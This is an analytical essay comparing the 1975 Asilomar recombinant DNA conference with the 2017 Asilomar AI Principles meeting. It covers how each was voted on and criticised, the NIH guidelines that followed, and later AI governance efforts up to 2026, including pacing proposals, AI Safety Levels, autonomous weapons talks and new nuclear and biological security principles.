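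Still, the threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the biologists passed a far more specific text by a larger margin. Berg called for a show of hands on the provisional statement as the lunch bell rang on the last day. Fredrickson puts the votes against it at four or five. The opponents included Watson, Lederberg, Cohen, Waclaw Szybalski and, by his own account, Philippe Kourilsky. Even five votes would be less than 4% of the scientists there, although nobody seems to have counted abstentions.

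The biologists had stronger reasons to agree. Their experiments were on hold, and Baltimore had told them at the start that if they could not reach consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. On the evening before the vote, a panel of lawyers told them that otherwise they might face negligence lawsuits and the secretary of labor might have the final say over their research. Fredrickson thought this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. In 2017, if a principle failed, it was dropped from the list and everyone's research continued as before.

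The two meetings also voted differently. In 1975 the final vote was on the whole statement, so a participant who disliked one containment level could accept it for the sake of the rest. The statement passed even though one man shouted that the committee had "prostituted" his working group's text. In 2017 each principle needed 90% support on its own, so participants could not make the same compromise.

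Much of the vagueness probably came in before anyone voted. FLI's staff made the draft list by looking for overlap among existing reports, which tends to remove details on which the reports differ. Tegmark described only one rejected principle, on consciousness, and it was no more a practical rule than the ones that passed. Someone would need the other rejected drafts and their scores to show that the threshold eliminated concrete proposals.

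### Whether 1975 was worth copying

A group of scholars who study science and democracy think the biologists' meeting, the standard used so far, is a bad one. Blue and Hogan report Ben Hurlbut's view that the Asilomar model "gets democracy wrong" because the public should decide together what it wants from a technology, and the people who stand to profit from it should not decide alone. They also agree with Shobita Parthasarathy, who called it a poor and politically dangerous model for governing new technologies. In their account, the experts decide what counts as a risk, and the public and regulators can only react.

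Critics objected at the time that the 1975 meeting was too closed. On its third day, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, whose signers included the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith. The group doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more of a say. According to Fredrickson, the participants never formally discussed the letter. Later that year Senator Ted Kennedy said of the scientists, as quoted by Stilgoe, "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

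The scientists' expertise was also limited, because they were experts on DNA and the question was what would happen if a germ escaped. When one working group presented its proposals, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that can cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they probably had too little.

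Stilgoe thinks scientists' control of the agenda also affects their answers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies* (2017), a podcast recorded ten months after the AI conference, he said that scientists who gather to assess risks tend to frame them in ways that lead to technical solutions. In discussions of superintelligence, he said, the answer was usually "more AI not less AI", supplied by engineers. Andrew Maynard, a risk researcher who had been at Asilomar, described technologists who worried about AI but did not want to tell the public because they feared people would restrict their research. Maynard thought they should speak up early, since people get angrier when they find out later.

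The biologists have a reasonable defence. Berg stressed that scientists raised the alarm before politicians, religious groups or journalists did. He told Grace that their openness had won them a lot of public trust. He also believed, according to Blue and Hogan, that the meeting succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address. The Future of Life Institute similarly defends its own invitation-only conferences, saying that meetings of experts improve "common understanding". But this defence works best for laboratory safety. It doesn't show that biologists should decide which uses of genetic engineering are desirable, or that AI researchers should decide how to share wealth.

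Berg himself saw a limit to the model. In a 2008 essay that Blue and Hogan quote, he advised scientists from publicly funded institutions to make common cause with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". In 2000 Alexander Capron, a lawyer who had addressed the 1975 meeting, held a workshop attended by many of the 1975 organisers. The participants agreed that the old model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

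By Berg's test, AI was already a doubtful case in 2017. Of the eight people on the conference's panel about creating human-level AI, four worked for DeepMind, IBM, Apple or Facebook, though Facebook's Yann LeCun was also a professor. Aguirre told Gizmodo that much of the real progress had come from "powerhouses" such as these companies. Berg's warning weakens any claim that the AI researchers could regulate the field by themselves, though it doesn't imply that they should have stayed silent.

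### Who attended and what outsiders could learn

Blue and Hogan overstate attendance at the 2017 meeting more than sixfold. They also list Meredith Whittaker among the critical scholars who were "conspicuously absent", but the caption to the group photograph Conn published lists her in the sitting row. Kate Crawford, whose later book Blue and Hogan cite as evidence of AI's existing harms, spoke on the panel about AI and law.

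The other five scholars on their list, among them Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, do not appear in Conn's record. The correct headcount also shows that the meeting was more exclusive than Blue and Hogan thought. So their main complaint still holds. FLI chose the participants, and nobody outside the meeting could change the text. The public could only sign it afterwards, and nearly 2,300 people had done so by the time of Gizmodo's report.

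Stilgoe considers the AI meeting "more inclusive than its biological predecessor", and it clearly was in its range of professions. The 1975 participants were nearly all molecular biologists, with a few lawyers, while the 2017 meeting included economists, philosophers, lawyers and campaigners. The 1975 meeting may have been more international. About 60 of its invitees came from 12 countries outside the United States, and a Soviet delegation took part. Alexander wrote that the 2017 attendees were mostly American and European, and that they realized they lacked good contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers, whose help they would need to prevent an arms race.

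The 1975 meeting was more open to the press. Sources disagree on how many journalists there were. Fredrickson writes that the organisers invited 16, Time's *Doomsday* counts 18 reporters, and the organisers' own report gives 21. The journalists had to agree not to file stories until the conference ended, but were then free to write about what they had seen. They could tape the sessions to help them write, but not broadcast the tapes. Speakers could ask for the official recording to stop, but none did. Michael Rogers of Rolling Stone reported Anderson's challenge to the working group and Watson's sudden call to end the moratorium.

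Outsiders could watch most of the 2017 talks online, but the discussions where people argued over the principles were covered by a policy against reporting who said what. According to Alexander, the policy was meant to stop people worrying about how others would report their words. Researchers may well speak more freely about a taboo subject if nobody will quote them. However, the policy also prevents outsiders from finding out who objected to a principle or why its wording changed. The public had no vote at either meeting, but in 1975 it could at least read about the argument.

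### Who could have written better rules

Critics of the wording want AI governance to set specific precautions for specific activities, as the 1975 conference did, while critics of the process want it to be more open than that conference was. Stilgoe makes both criticisms, and they are compatible because he wants governments and the public to have a larger part in writing the rules. The disagreement with FLI's defenders is therefore about whether anyone could have written specific rules in 2017 and who had the right to write them.

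Someone could have written more specific rules for systems that already existed. Hibbard proposed one, and Weld suggested the beginnings of another. Weld argued that the immediate danger from an AI system depends less on its intelligence than on its autonomy and what it can do in the world. Knight Capital's trading software was much less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but it lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo could not hurt anyone. A table that sorted systems by autonomy and power, with limits for each level, would have resembled the biologists' scheme. Weld warned that the limits would be extremely hard to specify, but the biologists had also found their levels hard to specify and published them as provisional.

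Rules for superintelligence were harder to make specific. The biologists could postpone work with toxin genes because they could recognise such an experiment. AI researchers in 2017 could have agreed to postpone building a dangerous self-improving system, but they probably couldn't have described the last step before building one well enough for a team to recognise it.

Who has the right to make rules matters more as the rules become more specific. A list of aspirations from about 160 invited people places little burden on anyone, so it hardly needs a mandate. Hibbard's rule would have forced companies to reveal trade secrets, and a rule on sharing AI's profits would have moved money from some people to others. AI researchers had a fair claim to help write technical limits on their own systems, as biologists did with containment, but they had no special claim to settle privacy, the use of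 AI in courts or the distribution of wealth. Specific rules on these subjects were also possible in 2017.

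## What each meeting changed

Within a year and a half of the 1975 meeting, American biologists who wanted federal research money had to follow rules based on its recommendations. The 2017 principles won thousands of signatures and the support of the California legislature, but nobody has had to follow them. Any influence they had was less direct, so it is harder to establish.

### How the 1975 recommendations became rules

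The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued its guidelines in July 1976. They still matched precautions to experiments, and they numbered the laboratory levels from P1 to P4, with a separate scale for weakened strains of *E. coli*.

Grace explains that NIH made compliance with the guidelines a condition of funding. Because most molecular biologists relied on public grants, this bound most of the field without a new law. Private companies and others who took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines, but Grace reports that they followed them voluntarily. Similar bodies in other countries also adopted the recommendations. According to Quartz, some participants argued to the heads of their universities that their work now required new facilities.

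NIH gradually relaxed the rules, as Berg and colleagues had advised. By 2015, Grace found, the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee outlasted most of the restrictions. Quartz dates it to 1976, although the 1975 statement already mentions it. By 1990 the committee was considering an experiment that put a marker gene into cancer patients, which had little to do with the risk of germs escaping from a laboratory. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual gene-therapy trials, widened its remit and renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee. Quartz's 2023 statement that the original committee "still functions" was therefore out of date.

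### Whether the rules prevented anything

The feared epidemics did not happen. Berg wrote that researchers had used recombinant DNA since 1975 without any major reported incident, and called the guidelines "remarkably effective". The guidelines changed what biologists did, but it is much less clear that they averted a disaster. If strict containment had been protecting people from a serious danger, accidents should have become more common as NIH loosened the rules, and there is no sign that they did.

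The experiments were probably safer than people feared. Grace argues that the new organisms were less alien than they seemed, because mutant organisms tend to be unusually weak and DNA often moves between species in nature. Scientists at the time knew only the first of these facts.

The 1975 conference's most likely benefit was to ordinary laboratory safety. Scientists from other fields were moving into this research quickly, without established safety habits. Berg and George Church both told Grace that encouraging physical precautions was among the meeting's most important results. Gloves and safety cabinets also protect people from natural germs, so they were worth having even if recombinant DNA was harmless. The moratorium, which delayed three types of experiment, had no such side benefit, and Grace thinks it is unlikely to have contributed to the science.

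The historian Luis Campos, cited in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025), says people remember the 1975 meeting as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of research, or an elitist attempt to escape regulation. The lack of accidents gives the second view some support, but only in hindsight.

### Signatures and resolutions

The Wikipedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* reports that 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the 2017 principles. Signing did not commit anyone to a particular action. Some later descriptions exaggerate the signatories' standing. A 2023 California resolution calls the second group "leaders in government, industry, and academia", although the public could sign.

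California's first resolution on the principles, ACR 215, passed in August 2018 with no votes against. Digital Democracy's *ACR 215* (2018), an online legislative record, lists six minutes of discussion on the Assembly floor and five in the Senate. The resolution expresses the legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and policy, but as a concurrent resolution it creates no legal duties. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) celebrated a "historic step" but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

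Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, in June 2023. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an official analysis of the measure, says that six years are "several lifetimes" in technology but finds the principles as relevant as ever. Broad statements stay relevant more easily than detailed ones. The Assembly adopted the resolution 74 to 0 in August. Open States' *ACR 96* (2023), an entry in a database of state legislation, lists no action after the resolution's referral to the Senate's judiciary committee nine days later. The session ended in 2024, so the resolution seems to have died in committee.

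The same analysis lists four bills that would have required action on AI. By July 2023, committees had held back two of them, one to create a state AI office and one to regulate automated decision tools. The sponsor of a third, which would have set up a working group, had postponed it until the following year. The fourth, which would have required an inventory of the state's own high-risk systems, was still waiting for a hearing. ACR 96, which required nothing, had no registered supporters or opponents.

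### Influence on later AI principles

The Future of Life Institute (2023) told a US Senate committee that the principles were among the "most influential frameworks" for governing AI. The institute was judging its own work, and the evidence for its claim is mostly that other sets of AI principles resemble the Asilomar list. In 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 sets, including Asilomar's, and found eight recurring themes, such as privacy, safety and human control of technology.

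Resemblance to the Asilomar principles is especially weak evidence of influence because FLI compiled its list from earlier reports, and later authors could have drawn the same themes from those reports without reading the principles. A citation at least shows that someone knew the list, as California's lawmakers clearly did. To show that the principles caused a policy, one would want its drafters to say that they took a provision from the list or would have left it out otherwise.

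Another way to judge the principles is to ask whether the things they call for have happened, whoever deserves the credit.

### Racing and self-improvement

Principle 5 is about AI teams cooperating on safety, and principle 22 is about strict control of systems that improve themselves. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quoted principle 20, that people should manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and stated that this was not happening. More than 10,000 people signed it, but the laboratories did not pause. The AI safety FAQ *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that later systems became substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4.

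By July 2026 many people inside the companies were worried about the race. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that their industry could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for companies and countries to slow it together. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

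The letter is strong evidence that principle 5 had not worked. Nine years after FLI published the principle, senior people at rival companies agreed that they needed to be able to cooperate on the pace of research and did not yet know how. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Scott Alexander had credited the 2017 meeting with creating common knowledge too, but only that safety research was respectable.

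Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly and that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make the risks worse. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

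The speed limit comes closest to giving principle 22 a definite meaning. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. The waiting period may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Like the biologists' rules, the limit applies to a recognisable event and forbids a particular activity for a stated time. But it is an experiment by one company, which presumably also decides which models count. Two weeks is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, as Parekh (2026) noted in the newsletter post *AI*.

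Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports several of the proposals but doubts the strategy behind them. Anthropic aims to lead the field so that rivals will copy its safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this strategy also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

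Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Berg's warning about corporate scientists applies here. NIH could make biologists comply by threatening their grants, but no public funder has that leverage over Anthropic or OpenAI, so binding rules would probably have to come from legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American AI legislation had "largely stalled" as of the end of November, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

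There is little reason to credit the 2017 principles with these proposals. The employees' statement does not mention the principles, and Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before the Asilomar meeting. Rapid AI progress in 2026 is a simpler explanation for why so many people wanted to slow down that year.

### Autonomous weapons

Principle 18, that people should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, added to a diplomatic effort already under way. States discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Before its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*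 (2026)).

Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol, according to Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters first accepted a "framework protocol", then an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. Russia still objected. By 3:30 on Saturday morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

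The convention works by consensus, so one country can block anything. This is a much stricter rule than FLI's 90% threshold, and the record directly shows its effect on a specific proposal. Tegmark complained that states were content to talk about the problem "for the 14th year". Campaigners told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently were already in use in a few conflicts, though not widely.

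### Superintelligence

Principle 23 permits the development of superintelligence if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits all of humanity. FLI no longer seems to think this is enough. Its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably".

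The ban proposed in FLI's statement is structured much like the biologists' deferral of certain experiments until containment improved, but it also gives the public a say in when the ban should end. The statement sets no measure of scientific consensus or public support, and FLI has no power to enforce it. Amodei's objection to stopping AI development shows that at least one leading company is far from accepting such a ban.

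### Safety levels borrowed from biology

The idea of matching precautions to danger reached AI companies through biology. Clark credits the 1975 meeting with shaping biosafety levels, the standard grades of laboratory precaution, though older practices for handling dangerous germs also contributed. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy with AI Safety Levels, which it said were loosely modelled on biosafety levels. The policy required stricter security and safeguards for models that could do more catastrophic harm.

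Anthropic first applied the third level in May 2025, to its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need those safeguards, but could not rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Berg and colleagues had recommended the same kind of caution under uncertainty. The large difference is that Anthropic wrote its own policy and has revised it several times since, whereas a biologist could not rewrite the NIH guidelines.

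If either Asilomar meeting deserves credit for Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, it is the 1975 one. Anthropic says it modeled them on biosafety levels, and the 2017 principles contain no levels.

Biologists themselves have had trouble extending the scheme. More than 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference, and some discussed "environmental safety levels" for engineered organisms deliberately released into soil or water. According to Clark, these discussions focused more on the need for an inclusive process than on clear regulatory lines, and some participants were frustrated that they did not get further. Containment levels suit organisms meant to stay in a laboratory, but most AI systems, like organisms designed for release, are meant for use outside one.

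### Another set of Asilomar principles

In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The meeting again produced a short list of broad statements, this time seven. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the conference's secretariat adopted the principles based on the discussions. Participants therefore did not have to approve each one, which had been required in 2017.

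Several of the seven are as general as anything from 2017. For example, AI "must protect human survival", and its governance "must be globally inclusive". The principle on nuclear weapons is firmer. AI systems must not "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause" their use, and human decision-makers must be able to review and override AI recommendations, even under severe time pressure. States should deploy new surveillance and nuclear command systems only when someone has shown that these systems reduce the risk of nuclear use. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the new system, as the 1975 statement did for weakened bacteria.

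Berke and colleagues present the list as the first statement of an "ongoing Asilomar Process", open to refinement as experience and capabilities develop. Their narrower subject made it easier to name something that AI must never do. They do not say how to show that a new command system lowers the risk of nuclear war, or who should judge the evidence.
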